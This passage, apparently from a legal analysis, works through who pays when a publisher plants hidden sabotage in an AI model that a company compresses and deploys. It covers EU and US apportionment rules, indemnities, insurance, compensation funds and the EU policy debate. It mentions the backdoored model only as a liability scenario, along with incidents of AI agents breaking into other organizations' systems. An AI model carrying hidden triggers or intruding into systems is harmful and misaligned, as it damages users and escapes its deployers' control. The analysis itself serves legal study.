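| The others absorb the missing share in proportion | €750,000 | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to €1,000,000 | Up to €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

To reallocate the missing €800,000 in proportion, the court compares only the parties who can pay. The deployer's 15% is three quarters of the remaining 20%, so it pays

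€150,000 + ¾ × €800,000 = €750,000

The host pays its own €50,000 and a quarter of the missing share, which makes €250,000.

The Directive lets the customers collect the full million from the deployer, if the deployer has the money. The deployer can then claim a share from the host, and whether it recovers €50,000 or €250,000 depends on national law. A German court would probably award €250,000, because section 426 of the German Civil Code divides the share of a joint debtor who can't pay among those who can.

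The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on liability, considers joint and several liability neither fair nor rational. Its *Joint and Several Liability* describes a defendant who is 5% responsible but pays everything because the others are bankrupt. The host in the example is also 5% responsible and could have to pay the whole loss, even though the deployer can still pay too. But if the host and the deployer pay only their own shares, customers who did nothing wrong lose €800,000.

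The percentages can also mislead. A 5% share compares the host's blame with that of others. It doesn't mean the host caused only €50,000 of the damage, because removing the model in time might have prevented all of it. This reasoning is convincing when one party's precaution would have stopped the whole loss, but less so when that is doubtful, for instance because the deployer downloaded the model before anyone reported it.

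### The rules of American states

CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, distinguishes three basic types of state rule: each defendant pays only its share, each can owe the full amount, or the state mixes the two. Alabama still makes defendants jointly and severally liable, meaning each can owe the full amount, according to the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026). Indiana limits each defendant to its share. Hawaii has generally abolished joint liability but keeps it for product liability and intentional wrongs, among other exceptions, according to White and Williams' chart *Joint and Several Liability* (2020).

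Minnesota has a complicated mixed rule. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages*, a defendant normally pays in proportion to its fault, but it owes the whole award if its fault is greater than 50% or it committed an intentional wrong. A company with 50% of the fault for a million-dollar loss therefore owes $500,000, and one with 51% owes the full million. Jurors who know this might adjust a percentage to get a victim paid. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an experiment with mock jurors that tests for such adjustments, including in a case of lost data.

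The same statute lets a court reallocate a share that can't be collected. But in *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014, on FindLaw), Minnesota's highest court held that the general provision can't make a defendant pay more if it is liable only for its own share. A separate provision for product cases reallocates the missing amount within the chain of manufacture and distribution. It is less clear whether the court's reasoning also limits that provision.

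Assume that the dollar loss and the shares are the same and that the publisher can't be traced. Assume also that section 230 doesn't protect the host and that the host isn't part of the product's chain of distribution.

| Rule | Company owes | Host owes | Victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Indiana | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
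| Minnesota, general rule | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Minnesota, product rule as written | $950,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as the cost of restoring files, but a negligent defendant generally pays only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering.

### When one party acted on purpose

If someone finds the publisher, it may argue that the company's carelessness should reduce what it owes. California rejects this argument for noneconomic losses. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles*, a 2020 decision summarized by Justia, a man died after sheriff's deputies pinned him to the ground with their knees. The jury found one deputy liable for battery and assigned him 20% of the responsibility. The state's highest court held that other people's negligence doesn't reduce an intentional wrongdoer's liability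 for these losses, so the deputy owed the entire award.

In California, an intentional wrongdoer also has no right to contribution from anyone else, as Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains. A publisher held liable there for an intentional wrong would have to pay the million and couldn't pass any of it on to the company.

It is harder to say whether the careless company can use the publisher's intent to reduce what it owes. The company will argue that most of the fault belongs to the publisher because sabotage is far worse than skipping a test. The victims will answer that the test was supposed to catch sabotage. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* supports their position. Under that section, a person who negligently fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong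 owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If section 14 applied to both the company and the host, the company would owe up to $950,000 and the host up to $850,000, though the victims could collect no more than $1 million in total.

Indiana's highest court refused to adopt section 14 in a lawsuit over a fatal crime on business premises. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), the state's statute counts intentional acts as fault and gives defendants no right of contribution. The court thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the criminal's share with no right to recover it. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota also compare intentional and negligent fault and generally limit each defendant to its share. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let a negligent defendant shift its liability onto a criminal whose act it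 should have foreseen or prevented.

Indiana courts allow a jury to assign a negligent property owner a larger share of the fault than the criminal if the crime would not have been possible without the owner's negligence.

Section 14 fits the host better than the company. A host that ignored proof that a model was malicious failed to guard against that very model. The company skipped a test that also catches accidental damage, and if nobody in its trade had heard of sabotage through compression, it is hard to say that its duty concerned the specific risk of sabotage.

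### Losses that need another legal basis

For losses outside the Directive, such as the business client's lost sales, files used partly for work, leaked personal data and the price of a useless assistant, victims have to rely on contract, fault or data protection law. Articles 12 to 14 don't apply to these claims, so national law also determines whether each of several defendants owes the whole loss. German law often makes each joint wrongdoer liable for the full amount, but the client must first show that each of them is liable at all.

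A contract can also cap what the business client receives. If its agreement with the company limits liability to €100,000 and the client loses €1,000,000 in sales, it can normally collect only €100,000. The client may bear the entire loss if the company wasn't at fault, the company promised nothing in the contract, and nobody can find the publisher. Private customers with the same assistant would still recover in full from the company if it is solvent.

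### Indemnities and the waiver for small software makers

Businesses often agree in advance how to divide a loss. CLM explains that contribution divides a loss according to fault, while indemnity moves the entire loss from one party to another. A company that buys a model can ask the vendor to promise to reimburse whatever the company has to pay its customers. Such a promise binds only the two businesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise notes that contracts between deployers and model providers don't allocate anything to the person harmed.

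An indemnity covers a loss only as far as the publisher can pay. A publisher with €50,000 can reimburse only 5% of a million-euro loss, even if it has agreed to cover all of it. The company should also check whether the indemnity excludes models that the customer has modified, because the publisher might argue that compression counts as a modification. Naming the permitted compression tool and settings in the contract would avoid that dispute.

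Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can agree to waive its right of recourse against that firm, provided that the firm is a micro or small enterprise. In EU law, that means fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The firm must meet these limits when it places the component on the market. Partner and linked companies count toward the limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify.

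The waiver supports innovation by small software makers and does not reduce what the customer can claim, because the maker of the finished product is liable to her anyway. But it would also benefit a dishonest publisher. A company that signed the waiver could pay its customers €1,000,000 and recover nothing from the publisher under Article 14, which has no exception for intentional harm. The company would have to argue that deception made the waiver invalid, or rely on national rules against excluding liability for one's own intentional acts.

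It is uncertain whether a company waives its right of recourse by downloading a model under an ordinary open license. These licenses usually disclaim liability in general terms, while a waiver under Article 12(2) requires an agreement to give up that right. A careful company should assume that a publisher will argue that the license is such an agreement.

### Insurance

Insurance can spread the loss among many deployers, but policies commonly exclude harm the insured caused on purpose. GRSM's *California Increases Potential Liability Exposure in Multi Defendant Cases* raises this problem for victims of intentional wrongs. The publisher's insurer would probably refuse to pay for harm from behavior the publisher planted. The exclusion shouldn't affect the deploying company's own policy, since that company intended no harm, but it may have to prove that it didn't know about the hidden behavior.

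Other exclusions may matter more to the company. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company with an ordinary liability policy should check whether its insurer has added one, and whether the policy covers lost data and purely financial loss.

Planted behavior is also awkward to insure because many claims can arrive together. Suppose that an insurer covers 5,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a €10,000 claim. On average it expects

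5,000 × 1% × €10,000 = €500,000

If an insurer has 5,000 policyholders, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, it will almost always receive between 30 and 70 claims a year. If all 5,000 run the same model, and the 1% is the chance that planted behavior in that model is activated, the average is still 50 claims a year. But the insurer receives no claims in most years and 5,000 in a bad one, at a cost of €50 million. It needs far larger reserves, so it will charge more or limit what it pays for any single model.

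This weakens the case for holding deployers strictly liable, which depends on their ability to spread the cost. Blycha and colleagues warn that without insurance or other ways to manage the exposure, the scale of the risk would discourage the use of AI agents. Insurers can reduce the problem by asking for test results on the compressed copy and by limiting how many of their customers depend on one model.

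### Compensation funds

If the software company goes bankrupt, joint and several liability may give the victims very little. Article 8(5) of the Directive allows but does not require member states to pay them from an existing compensation scheme for the sector or to set up a new one, preferably without public money. The provision applies when nobody is liable under the Directive, or when those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist.

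*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests adapting two American legal schemes to AI supply chains. The Superfund law on polluted land makes each contributor liable for its share of the cleanup unless it can show otherwise. The vaccine injury fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would spare the customer most of the experiments with compressed copies, and the paper proposes it as a supplement to fault-based liability.

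Money for a compensation fund is harder to collect for AI than for vaccines. The vaccine fund receives a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, but a free model download has no price or seller to tax. A levy on commercial deployers would be easier to collect. If 50,000 of them paid €20 a year, the fund would receive €1,000,000, enough to cover the missing €800,000 in the example once a year.

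A flat levy charges careful and careless deployers the same, so it doesn't encourage testing. The fund could give a discount to companies that test the copy they run, and it could take over the victims' claims in case someone later finds the publisher. It would also have to decide whether to pay businesses, which Article 8(5) doesn't cover.

### The dispute over new EU rules

In the autumn of 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether the EU needs more liability rules for AI. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrawn it in 2025. In February 2025, the tech industry said the revised product liability rules covered the matter (Euronews, 2025). Incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems later revived the debate.

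In the plenary on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to propose the legislation again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should meet the same standard. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

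Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. She said that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which don't yet apply, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that the Commission had supported the proposal, but the member states were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability.

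The center-right isn't united on this. Axel Voss, a German conservative who handled the withdrawn proposal in Parliament, included liability in his call for an international inspection regime. A member of his staff argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules take effect only after harm and don't require companies to redesign anything. The staff member expects companies to need insurance, but cites a Commission figure that 85% of products and services in the EU's internal market are already insured. The figure doesn't show whether those policies cover AI.

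Each side is right about part of the example. The private customer doesn't need a new law, because from 9 December the Directive treats the maker of an AI assistant much like the maker of a phone charger. The business client can't use the Directive, and the AI Act doesn't solve that problem. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, told Jahangir that fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. Kokalari's point about competitiveness is more serious, because a small software company would find lawsuits and insurance harder to afford than a large rival would. But its business customers may be small too, and van Sparrentak argued in 2025 that the rules would protect small companies.

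The withdrawn proposal would have helped the business client only a little. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, but the client would still have had to show the fault. The proposal's special rules on obtaining evidence covered only high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding assistant is not one.

According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a 2024 study for Parliament discussed mixing strict and fault-based liability and proposed replacing the AI directive with a broader regulation on liability for software generally. A regulation would apply directly in every member state, and if it covered business losses, it could let the client claim against the company without proving fault. Rules that only made fault easier to prove would not help anyone recover the missing €800,000 from the publisher, because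 nobody can find it.
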